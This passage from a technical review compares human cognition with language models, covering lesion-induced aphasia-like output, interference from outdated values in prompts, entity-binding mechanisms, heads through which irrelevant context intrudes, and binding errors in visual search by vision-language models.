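| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sound | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, going off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* concludes from comparisons like this that language breaks down differently in people and models. But the table mostly compares people with models that were barely impaired, so it provides little evidence of how a severely damaged model differs from a patient. The lesioned models' results are nearly identical to the intact models'. The intact models already repeated themselves and went off topic, probably in part because they always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. The averages also include many mild lesions and lesions to late layers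 that did almost nothing.

The combinations of symptoms are consistent with the researchers' conclusion. In a smaller set of texts scored by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only 3 did in models. Fifty of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model texts. Part of the difference may arise because symptoms that are rare in models have few chances to occur together.

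### Searching for a lesion that produces a given type

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) reverses the procedure. The researchers chose a type of aphasia and searched for attention heads whose removal would produce it. They first trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts of people telling the Cinderella story or explaining how to make a sandwich, along with 259 examples of garbled model output. The classifier assigns a text to one of five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for two milder types, or "model scrambles".

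The search removes each head individually and ranks the heads by the probability the classifier then assigns to the target type. It then removes heads cumulatively in that order until the probability exceeds 0.5, and finally restores any head whose removal was unnecessary. Across 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. In Llama-2-13B, removing 101 heads reduced the Cinderella story to a few broken phrases, though the model still answered that it knew the story.

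The class for scrambles is an important improvement. An earlier method matched each lesioned model to the patients whose speech its output most resembled, but human experts judged those outputs to be machine failures. When the researchers applied that method to 42 of their own test cases, it reached the intended type in only 2, while the new search reached it in 38.

Broca and Wernicke lesions of the same model shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across 13 pairs of lesions, they shared 517 heads, three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. This is strong evidence against two separate sets of heads, at least for lesions found this way. It does not show that the shared heads have a special role in language, because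 heads that matter for everything a model does would also appear in both lesions.

The search also has a weakness that the other studies avoid. It can choose from up to 1,600 heads, so it can find a combination that happens to make one particular answer Broca-like. On new prompts, only 1 of 184 answers from models with Broca or Wernicke lesions showed the intended type of aphasia. If the lesion had disabled a grammar system, the model should have made grammatical errors on these prompts too. The lesions did impair the models beyond the original prompts, lowering the median score on 15 short questions from 8.5 to 4. Restoring a single head often removed the aphasia-like pattern, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13 per cent resembled healthy speech.

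Steering produced more consistent results. The researchers took their steering directions from the difference between a model's internal states while reading patients' speech and healthy speech. On new prompts, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 Broca-steered answers as Broca-like and 9 as Wernicke-like. Of the 77 Wernicke-steered answers, at least one expert labelled 44 as Wernicke-like and 13 as Broca-like. Because the directions come from patients' speech, they may capture a style of speaking that the model can imitate. The apparent double dissociation therefore doesn't establish that the model has separate mechanisms, just as an actor can imitate both types of aphasia without having a separate brain system for each.

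### Resemblance to a type and a full profile

A method that assigns every output to the nearest type of aphasia will find aphasia even in random text. If Broca's and Wernicke's are the only options, it has to choose one of them. The types are also rough groupings of patients whose symptoms differ considerably, so a match with the average patient leaves many symptoms unspecified.

The similarity scores in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* can be misleading. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of symptoms, the closest match to Broca's aphasia was damage to gate matrices, at 0.67. Damage to key matrices scored higher, at 0.70, for similarity to healthy speakers. One gate lesion made a model write "the" repeatedly, which the scorer marked as short and simplified speech. People with Broca's aphasia also speak in short phrases, but they tend to leave out words like "the".

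Matching a patient group's full profile of symptoms is a stricter test than matching one symptom, because the model can fail in more ways. To match Broca's aphasia, a damaged model must produce short phrases, drop function words, keep most of its comprehension and avoid symptoms that are rare in these patients. Few rival accounts predict all of this, so a full match would be stronger evidence than short phrases alone. It would still be behavioural evidence, and would not show that the damaged part of the model does what the damaged part of the brain does.

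### When another language model scores the answers

A symptom profile is reliable only if the answers behind it are scored accurately. Researchers use language models as scorers because 112,426 answers are too many to mark by hand, but these scorers often disagree with experts and with one another. For the six symptoms that *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* most associates with feed-forward damage, Gemini's agreement with human experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

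The researchers had Gemma 4, another Google model, rescore 300 outputs for ten symptoms. It agreed with Gemini on 93.6 per cent of the marks, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most symptoms are absent from most texts. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46. On another set of outputs, scores from both models showed differences of similar size between key and feed-forward lesions (9.2 points for Gemini and 9.9 for Gemma 4), but the models differed on which symptoms were more common after which lesion. A third scorer, a Qwen model, agreed with Gemini hardly more than would be expected by chance (kappa 0.03).

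Scorers can also mistake machine failures for human symptoms. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, experts identified 77 steered answers as model scrambles. A DeepSeek model correctly labelled only 23 of them and gave the others labels meant for human speech. The trained classifier correctly labelled 51. However, it correctly labelled only 42 of the 92 Wernicke transcripts among the human transcripts held out from its training, so its Wernicke labels for models deserve less trust than its Broca labels.

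Attention and feed-forward lesions also differ in simple counts that do not require a scorer, such as the share of repeated words and the proportion of very short answers. This supports the claim that the two kinds of damage have different effects. The more interesting claim, that feed-forward damage particularly affects meaning, still relies on Gemini to identify when a meaning is unclear.

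## Memory interference: outdated information competing with current information

Psychologists distinguish two ways similar memories interfere with each other. In proactive interference, old information disrupts memory for new information, as when someone who has changed a password keeps typing the previous one. In retroactive interference, new information disrupts memory for old information, as when the same person struggles to recall the previous password.

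Language models face similar competition when a prompt gives several values for the same thing. Suppose a prompt contains this list:

visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; tools: ruler; visual art: Basquiat; tools: hammer

If a prompt first gives "visual art" the value Braque, later Pollock, and finally Basquiat, the current value is Basquiat. A model that answers "Braque" or "Pollock" when asked for the current value makes an error that looks like proactive interference. If the question asks for the first value, answering "Pollock" or "Basquiat" looks like retroactive interference. Every value is still in the prompt, so the model has selected the wrong one rather than forgotten the right one.

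### Accuracy falls as updates accumulate

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models lists in which each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values. They shuffled the updates so the same category never came twice in a row, then asked for the latest value in every category. As the number of values grew, accuracy fell in every model, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. The decline was roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but the length of text a model could accept had no significant effect.

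With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came just before the latest one. With more updates, models also gave older values. With the most updates, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the list, so competition from outdated values does not explain every error.

More updates also make the prompt longer, which might itself cause errors. Wang and Sun tested this by keeping the list the same length and varying how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with two categories to below 5 per cent with 46. Neither length nor the number of outdated values in each category can explain this drop, because both stayed the same.

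*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct control, comparing prompts of equal length with and without outdated values for the variable in the question. Models of about 70 billion parameters made errors when the prompt contained 64 outdated values, but made none on equally long prompts without outdated values. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it gave an outdated value of the right variable.

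Some newer models have overcome the simplest form of the problem. With 256 outdated values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. But Guo and colleagues found that more recent models often failed on logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between places. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state. Each move in these logs depends on earlier ones, so some of the errors may be reasoning errors rather than interference.

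### Instructions to forget

People can reduce proactive interference by deliberately disregarding what they learned earlier. Wang and Sun tried to produce the same effect in language models by inserting an instruction near the end of the list to forget all previous updates to a category. This raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points with 100 updates per category. Errors also shifted to cluster on the values just before the instruction. Models could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the list, but this did not help them retrieve it.

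Wang and Sun got better results by interrupting the list with a fake exchange, in which a question about the current values received an invented reply, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new request. With this interruption, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well on 150 updates as it had on 30 to 45 without it. The interruption apparently made earlier values less likely to interfere with the current ones, although accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

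In the human experiments that Wang and Sun cite, additional outdated information stops impairing recall after a certain point. Psychologists attribute this to people discarding old associations from working memory. Wang and Sun conclude that models also have a limited working memory but lack this ability. Their experiments show a limit on performance, which could have several causes inside a model.

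### One process or two?

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared interference from older information with interference from newer information in 39 models. They used the same lists to test both, asking for either the first or the latest value in each category. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25 per cent for first values and 3 per cent for latest values. Every model had a larger area under its accuracy curve for first values, and the average difference was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the differences. People in comparable experiments usually have more trouble recalling the older information.

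Chattaraj and Raj argue that the two kinds of interference involve different processes, with retroactive interference depending on whether the original information survives later updates and proactive interference depending on whether attention can select the latest value. One piece of evidence is that scores for the two were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21). But with 39 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

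They also found that model size explained 49 per cent of the variation in scores for first values but only 6 per cent for latest values. The sizes of commercial models are estimates, and some look doubtful. For example, they assigned GPT-4.1-nano the same 1,760 billion parameters as the full GPT-4.1. Wang and Sun, who analysed only open models, found that size did predict resistance to proactive interference.

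The errors differed less than the paper's description of "qualitatively different" failures suggests:

| Wrong answer | Asked for first value | Asked for latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Anything else | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Both conditions produced mainly the same two kinds of error, in somewhat different proportions. Chattaraj and Raj add that with three values per category, wrong answers came from late in the list when they asked for the first value and from early in the list when they asked for the latest. This difference is partly built into the task, because a wrong answer can only be the second or third value when the first is correct, and the first or second when the latest is correct.

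Some individual scores support their claim better than the overall correlation does:

| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 178.3 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 139.6 | 131.0 |

Both scores rise from Llama 3.2 to Llama 4, but from Llama 4 to Claude one falls and the other rises. This pattern is Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association, which rules out a single process with a monotonic effect on each score. Three models with this pattern are easier to find when 39 are tested than when only three are, but the differences between Llama 4 and Claude are large.

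Even so, the models may not differ in the two processes that Chattaraj and Raj propose. Differences in overall ability and in preference for early values could produce the same pattern. Greater ability would raise both scores, while a stronger preference for early values would raise one and lower the other. The models also differ in training and in how reliably they follow instructions, so comparing them is much less controlled than comparing two lesions in copies of one model. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot rule out a single process with two bottlenecks.

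### How models retrieve bound items

To answer any of these questions, a model must track which value belongs to which category, which is a form of binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used activation patching to test whether nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve bound items by position or by name, the two procedures in the café example.

In their example, one prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. Another says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, then asks what Ann loves. They copied the state at the end of the Ann prompt into the run on the Tim prompt:

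| Answer after the patch | What the copied state contained |
|---|---|
| Jam | The position of the answer (second in the list) |
| Ale | The name "Ann" |
| Pie | A pointer to the word "pie", or the finished answer |
| Tea | Nothing that changed the answer |

To test whether the patched state contained a pointer or the answer itself, the researchers changed the Ann prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word that did not appear in the Tim prompt. The patched model did not answer "cod", so the state must have contained a pointer to a word that was missing from the Tim prompt. When they patched one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by then it had retrieved the word itself.

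Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Models need the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. When a model processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so it cannot store "tea" with Tim's name for a later search.

With 20 groups of items in the list, the positional mechanism controlled nearly all answers about the first and last groups but only about 20 per cent of those about the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the position in the copied state. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combination with a simple model, in which each possible answer receives

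score = bell curve centred on the position + bonus if the name matches + bonus if the pointer matches

They fitted the size of each term and the width of the bell curve to the patching results. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the resulting predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the language model's. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all the answers as equally likely (0.50).

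This account predicts that models should make most of their errors in the middle of a list and often choose a neighbouring item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed neighbour errors in patched runs, in which they made the three mechanisms point to different items. In an ordinary run, all three point to the same item, so the experiment does not show that a blurred position causes errors in ordinary runs.

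Extending the account to outdated information is an inference across studies, because each item in these lists appeared only once. In a list of updates, the name "visual art" matches every value the category has had, so a model needs information about order to find the latest one. If that information is imprecise, the model should often choose a value just before the latest, as Wang and Sun found when there were few updates. But the positional mechanism was precise at the end of a list, where the latest values tend to be.

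### Two entities at one position

Models might also confuse neighbouring items for another reason. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience. Their probe could recover two traits from the model's state at the end of a sentence about one character: that character's and the previous character's. It read the two traits from largely unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

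The patching results make it unlikely that the model confuses neighbouring characters on simple questions by reading the wrong slot. Changing the prior-entity slot affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on answers about whether anyone was tall or which character was tall. A probe could therefore read information in the model that the model did not use to answer the questions about tallness.

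This limitation could cause a different kind of error when a sentence attaches two relationships to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey's example is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." On questions such as what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger open models made regular errors. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences stated the same facts.

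Bogdan and Lindsey initially expected the models to understand these sentences and planned to study how they did it. The failure fits the mechanism they had found, but they did not predict it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly, but the behavioural test cannot show whether these two models use the prior-entity slot more flexibly or avoid the problem in another way.

### Updates that leave the old record in place

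When something changes in a story, a language model could update its record immediately, or keep the original record and work out the change when a question requires it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of immediate updating, using stories in which objects are put into, removed from or moved between seven boxes. They trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of the question. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes identified the contents of the box in question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy (chance was about 50 per cent), but probes for the location of every object scored below 30 per cent (chance was about 12 per cent). The model seems to gather what it needs for one box when the question arrives, without maintaining an up-to-date record of all seven.

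Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this with interventions. The prompt puts a rabbit in box R, a sock in box S and a toy in box T, then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what R contains. If the model had rewritten its record after the swap, patching the state at the end of the swap sentence should have changed the answers for all the boxes. That patch mainly affected the box in question, while patching the state just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. Information about the sock also reached the answer from its first mention in the prompt. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model keeps the original pairs and redirects its search from R to S.

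In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads answered 89 per cent of questions correctly. The full model answered all of them, and random sets of 38 heads answered 34 per cent, about chance with three objects. One group of heads in the circuit controls which part of the prompt the model attends to. When Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. When the pattern came from a prompt with different objects in the same places, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26.

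The original record remains available after the swap, so a failure to redirect the search should produce the outdated answer, "rabbit", which would be proactive interference. Oh and Demberg's experiment covered only a single swap, and it could not test this prediction in Gemma 2 9B because that model made no errors. The mechanism also differed between model families. Gemma models matched information in the query with information in the keys, whereas Llama models relied mainly on the keys.

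Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed from a box, models use a tag that suppresses the object's name as an answer. The tag is global, so it suppresses the name whichever box the question is about. If someone removes an apple from one box, the model could therefore fail to report an apple that is still in another. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of failure, found them in the models' answers and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a fit to errors that were already known.

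### Old values and attention

Guo and colleagues made the most direct connection between outdated answers and a model's internal states. They first checked whether models that gave an old value had lost the current one. On these errors, a probe of the final layer assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it between 3 and 6 per cent. The current value could therefore still be decoded from the final layer, although this does not show that the models used it.

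They then measured how Qwen divided its attention between old and current values. The share on old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly. To test whether this contributed to the errors, they paired each of 120 failed prompts with a successful one that had the same values in the same places but assigned the earlier values to other variables. Replacing the keys of the old values with those from the successful run closed 49 per cent of the gap between the two runs in how strongly they favoured the current value. Replacing the current value's key instead widened the gap by 21 per cent. This suggests that the model fails because the old values are too easy to find, not because the current one is too hard to find.

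Guo and colleagues identified individual attention heads that promote old values in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that makes the same kind of error. Removing these heads corrected 38 per cent of errors on new prompts, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 9 per cent. The behaviour, the lesions and a suitable control were all tested in the same model, so the link between the heads and the errors does not depend on combining studies. But most of the errors remained, and it is unclear whether similar heads matter in larger models.

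Sheer numbers may be part of the problem. Guo and colleagues use a one-layer transformer to show how several old values can together attract more attention than the current one. Suppose there are *n* old values and the current value receives *a* times as much attention as each of them. Then

current value's share of attention = *a* / (*a* + *n*)

If *a* is 20, the current value's share is 91 per cent with 2 old values, 50 per cent with 20 and 9 per cent with 200. Plotted against the logarithm of *n*, the middle of this curve is nearly straight, much like the decline that Wang and Sun found. The resemblance is suggestive, but it is inferred by comparing separate studies.

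Crowding alone also doesn't fully explain the errors. In this example, the current value always receives 20 times as much attention as any single old value, so a model that copied the value with the most attention would always be right. Chattaraj and Raj still found many errors when models chose their most probable answer. Some old values must therefore gain a further advantage, possibly from their position. When Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old preference closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 15 to 37 per cent, even though the text clearly described the preference as a past one.

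### Heads through which irrelevant context intrudes

Irrelevant text can also reduce accuracy when it offers no competing answer. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. This is not proactive interference, which requires an earlier answer to the question, but it is a useful comparison because the researchers searched directly for the attention heads responsible.

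They gave each attention head an intrusion score, averaged over many prompts:

intrusion = attention to the irrelevant text × loss of direct support for the correct answer

Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on the irrelevant text, and its contribution to the logit of "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Its score is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If its contribution rises instead, its score is zero.

To test whether high-scoring heads cause errors, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of them in each of four models from attending to the added text. They chose the heads using simple factual questions. On four other tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, blocking these heads recovered an average of 57 per cent of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. In one test, an irrelevant sentence reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 64 to 47 per cent, and blocking the heads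 raised it to 59 per cent.

The correct answer, "Berlin," lost support mostly because the heads contributed less to it from the question itself. The heads also promoted words from the irrelevant text, such as "computers," but what they took from that text had almost no direct effect on "Berlin."

Jingcheng Niu and colleagues had earlier identified 36 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words merely because they appear in the prompt. None of these is among the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores. This shows little beyond the fact that the two sets differ, because two sets of these sizes chosen at random would share only 0.7 heads on average, and none about half the time.

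Kukreja and colleagues also ranked heads by how well they retrieve answers from helpful text. The top 20 retrieval heads and the top 20 intrusion heads had 3 to 6 heads in common, depending on the model. The two groups are largely distinct, as they say, but the overlap is well above chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups shared 3 heads, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance. Blocking all 20 intrusion heads, including the shared ones, recovered only about 31 per cent of the lost accuracy.

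The remaining heads allow a test for a double dissociation. Kukreja and colleagues blocked either the heads that were only in the intrusion group or those that were only in the retrieval group, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit:

| Model | Helpful text, intrusion heads blocked | Helpful text, retrieval heads blocked | Long irrelevant text, intrusion heads blocked | Long irrelevant text, retrieval heads blocked |
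|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | −0.49 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.03 | −0.30 | +0.37 | +0.09 |

In Llama and GPT-2 XL, retrieval heads contribute more to the use of helpful text, and intrusion heads contribute more to the harm done by irrelevant text. Mistral shows the same pattern except when the irrelevant text is a single short sentence. The pattern doesn't hold in Pythia or Qwen. Blocking Pythia's intrusion heads disrupts its use of helpful text more than blocking its retrieval heads does, and blocking Qwen's intrusion heads slightly weakens the correct answer even when the added text is irrelevant.

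## Visual search and binding errors in vision-language models

Binding matters for pictures as well as lists. To describe a green L and a red T, a model has to register the two colours, the two shapes, and which colour goes with which shape. If it pairs them wrongly, it may report a green T that isn't there, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

### Treisman's account of visual search

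In a visual search task, people look for a target among distractors and say as quickly as possible whether it is present. Looking for a green T among red Ts is a feature search, because colour alone identifies the target. Looking for a green T among green Ls and red Ts is a conjunction search, because every distractor shares either the target's colour or its shape, and only the combination identifies it.

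Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that people register simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, but must attend to one location at a time to combine its features into an object. Finding a target by a single feature should therefore take about as long among 30 items as among 5, while finding one by a conjunction of features should take longer with every added item. People who cannot attend to each object should sometimes combine features from different objects, an error called an illusory conjunction.

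In Treisman and Gelade's first experiment, six people searched for a target in displays of up to 30 letters. When a single feature identified the target, each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds to the search. When the target was a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at an estimated 60 milliseconds per letter checked. Someone who checks letters one by one finds the target about halfway through on average, but has to check them all to be sure it is absent. Search time should therefore rise about half as fast when the target is present as when it is absent, and the measured ratio was 0.43.

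Later theories explain such results differently. *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* describes two revisions. In one, people suppress items with non-target features. In the other, guided search, features steer attention towards likely targets. So even in people, slower search with more items does not show how attention selects them.

### Search accuracy in models

A vision-language model divides a picture into patches, converts each patch into a vector and processes these vectors together with the text. A model that has to answer immediately processes all the patches in parallel and has little chance to examine objects one by one. If Treisman's theory applies to such models, they should do well at feature search and badly at conjunction search in crowded pictures.

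Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested visual search in four commercial models, including GPT-4o, measuring accuracy instead of reaction time. In feature search, where the target was a green circle among red ones, the models were always correct, whether there were 4 distractors or 50. In conjunction search, where the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as objects were added.

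The conjunction search also required models to tell an L from a T, which may be harder than telling green from red. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) separated the difficulty of telling shapes apart from that of searching for a conjunction by asking models to find a yellow square. When all the distractors were yellow circles, the models had to distinguish the shapes, and they were highly accurate in flat images. When the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, the models made more errors as the display grew. Difficulty telling shapes apart therefore cannot explain the whole effect, at least for squares and circles.

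Campbell and colleagues also predicted which scenes would produce binding errors. They counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could report a yellow X. When models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects, they made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets.

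### Finding an object by its position

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) examined the internals of Qwen2-VL-7B to see how it binds features. They gave the model a picture and a caption that described every object but one, and it had to describe the one left out of the caption.

Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue". In a second picture the objects have swapped places, but the caption and the correct answer are the same. Assouel and colleagues used activation patching to copy the outputs of attention heads at the last word from the second run into the first. Patching a head that carries the missing object's colour should change nothing, but patching one that carries its position should change the answer to "red",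 because the blue circle's position in the second picture is the red square's position in the first. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. Patches from a picture with a different missing object identified heads in layers 21 to 27 that carry the colour itself. The model apparently locates the object first and then retrieves its features from that position.

A further intervention supports this. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the attention keys at two positions, then used it to swap the position information of two objects without changing the rest of their keys. When asked for one object's colour, the model then gave the other's. The swap was 93 to 99 per cent effective in layers 21 to 28 and much less effective in earlier layers.

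They then connected this mechanism to errors. The model's internal states distinguished positions less clearly when objects shared features. In pictures of this kind, the researchers replaced the state at the last word in layer 18 with an average state from pictures of more distinct objects, in which the missing object was in the same place. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy:

| Grid of objects | Distinct objects | Objects sharing features | Sharing features, state replaced |
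|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement state also specified the correct location, so it would correct any error caused by choosing the wrong location, whatever the reason for that choice. The result shows that many errors arise before the model retrieves the colour. Assouel and colleagues say it is unclear why shared features weaken the position information.

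### Shared codes for features

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, proposed a reason. If a model uses the same internal code for "green" in a green T and a green L, its states for the two objects overlap and may interfere with each other. A separate code for each combination of colour and shape would prevent this.

They tested the proposal with representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar a model's internal states are for different inputs and compares the pattern with what a theory predicts. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in every combination of four colours and four shapes, at 81 positions. They averaged the states for each combination and correlated every pair of averages. The two kinds of code predict different similarities (the 0.5 is illustrative):

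| Pair | Shared feature codes | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| Green T and green T | 1 | 1 |
| Green T and green L | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green T and red L | 0 | 0 |

The measured pattern correlated at 0.93 with the prediction for shared codes and at 0.63 with the prediction for separate codes. Both predictions give every combination a similarity of 1 with itself, and, using the values in the table, they correlate with each other at 0.63. Perfectly shared codes would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.63 with the prediction for separate codes, so the second figure is not evidence that the model also uses some separate codes.

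On its own, this is a weak test of the binding account. A green T and a green L look alike, so almost any system that processes images would treat them as similar. Each picture also contained only one letter, so no other letter could interfere with it.

A model with overlapping codes may still encode which features belong together. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that a probe could recover this information almost perfectly from the full set of image patches. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that large image models develop object binding without a component designed for it. Errors may therefore arise when a model retrieves this information, as the position experiments also suggest.

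Haputhanthri and colleagues next measured attention in pictures with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Qwen2.5-VL directed more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target. This fits the interference account, but guided search predicts the same pattern in people who search successfully. The averages also combine pictures the model got right with ones it got wrong, so they do not show that misdirected attention causes errors.

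### Search heads

If objects interfere with one another, dealing with them one at a time should help. The developers of another model, Molmo-7B, trained it to count by pointing, which means writing each object's coordinates before giving the total. Although the training did not specify where the model's attention should go, Haputhanthri and colleagues found that as Molmo wrote each object's coordinates, its attention concentrated on that object. The match was closest in layer 19.

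Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether this attention controlled the coordinates by taking the attention pattern from when Molmo pointed at one object and inserting it when the model was about to point at another. The model became more likely to write the first object's coordinates, and the effect peaked sharply in layer 19. They call the attention heads responsible "search heads".

The swaps also revealed how Molmo tracks its progress through a set of objects. Suppose it normally points at eight objects in a fixed order. If it receives the pattern for object 5 when it should point at object 2, it points at 5, continues with 6, and never returns to objects 2 to 4. If it receives the pattern for object 2 when it should point at object 5, it points at 2 again and then goes to 5, not 3. The model therefore does not simply move to whichever object follows the last one in the order. It seems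 to keep track of how far through the order it has got, although it could do this by rereading the coordinates it has already written.

Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Preventing even a few of them from attending to the picture lowered accuracy substantially, while doing the same to random heads did not. This shows that the heads matter for the task, but not that they are specific to search.

### Training a model to point

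Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search pictures, none of which contained more than one target. One copy learned to answer directly, while the other learned to write the coordinates, shape and colour of one object after another before answering. Both were nearly perfect on test pictures with one target, but only the copy that described objects first remained accurate when there were more. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the direct copy had probably learned a shortcut, such as looking for an odd one out.

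The counting results are less informative. The researchers trained both copies on pictures with up to 10 objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The direct copy's accuracy fell to zero on the larger numbers, but its training had never included an answer above 10.

The copy trained to point also received far more information about each training picture. To find out what mattered, the researchers replaced the coordinates with dots in one version and put each object's description before its coordinates in another. Both versions did worse than the one that wrote the coordinates first, so longer answers and object descriptions do not explain the whole benefit. After training to point, the model directed more attention to the target and much less to the distractors.

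### What the sequence adds to a behavioural resemblance

Falling accuracy in crowded pictures is weak evidence for a binding problem, because many theories predict it. The binding account also made two predictions that could have failed: that the model would internally use shared codes and attend to objects that share features, and that processing objects one at a time would reduce errors. Treisman and Gelade defended their own theory similarly, accepting that each of their experiments allowed other interpretations but arguing that several independent predictions from one theory would together support it more strongly.

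Interventions show that some links in the sequence are causal: Qwen2-VL uses position to retrieve colours, a better position state prevents some errors, and search heads influence where Molmo points. The evidence that shared codes misdirect attention, and that misdirected attention causes errors, is still correlational. Training to point changed both attention and accuracy, but it altered the whole model. A more direct test would reduce attention to feature-sharing distractors without retraining and check whether binding errors became less common.

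Other work supports the remedy without requiring a model to point. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each picture and told models to scan it in order. GPT-4o's average score on flat images rose from 0.48 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects accuracy both when the target is present and when it is absent. Instructions without the lines did not produce this improvement.

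However, ordinary practice can also improve search. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to locate a 2 among 5s of the same colour, or the reverse, using only the correct answers. Its accuracy also improved on displays with more distractors than it had seen in training, and on finding a T among Ls. Improvement after training to point is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model lacked serial attention. But practice did not improve GPT-4o's search for a combination of shape and colour, where the binding account predicts the most difficulty.

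### People and models on the same images

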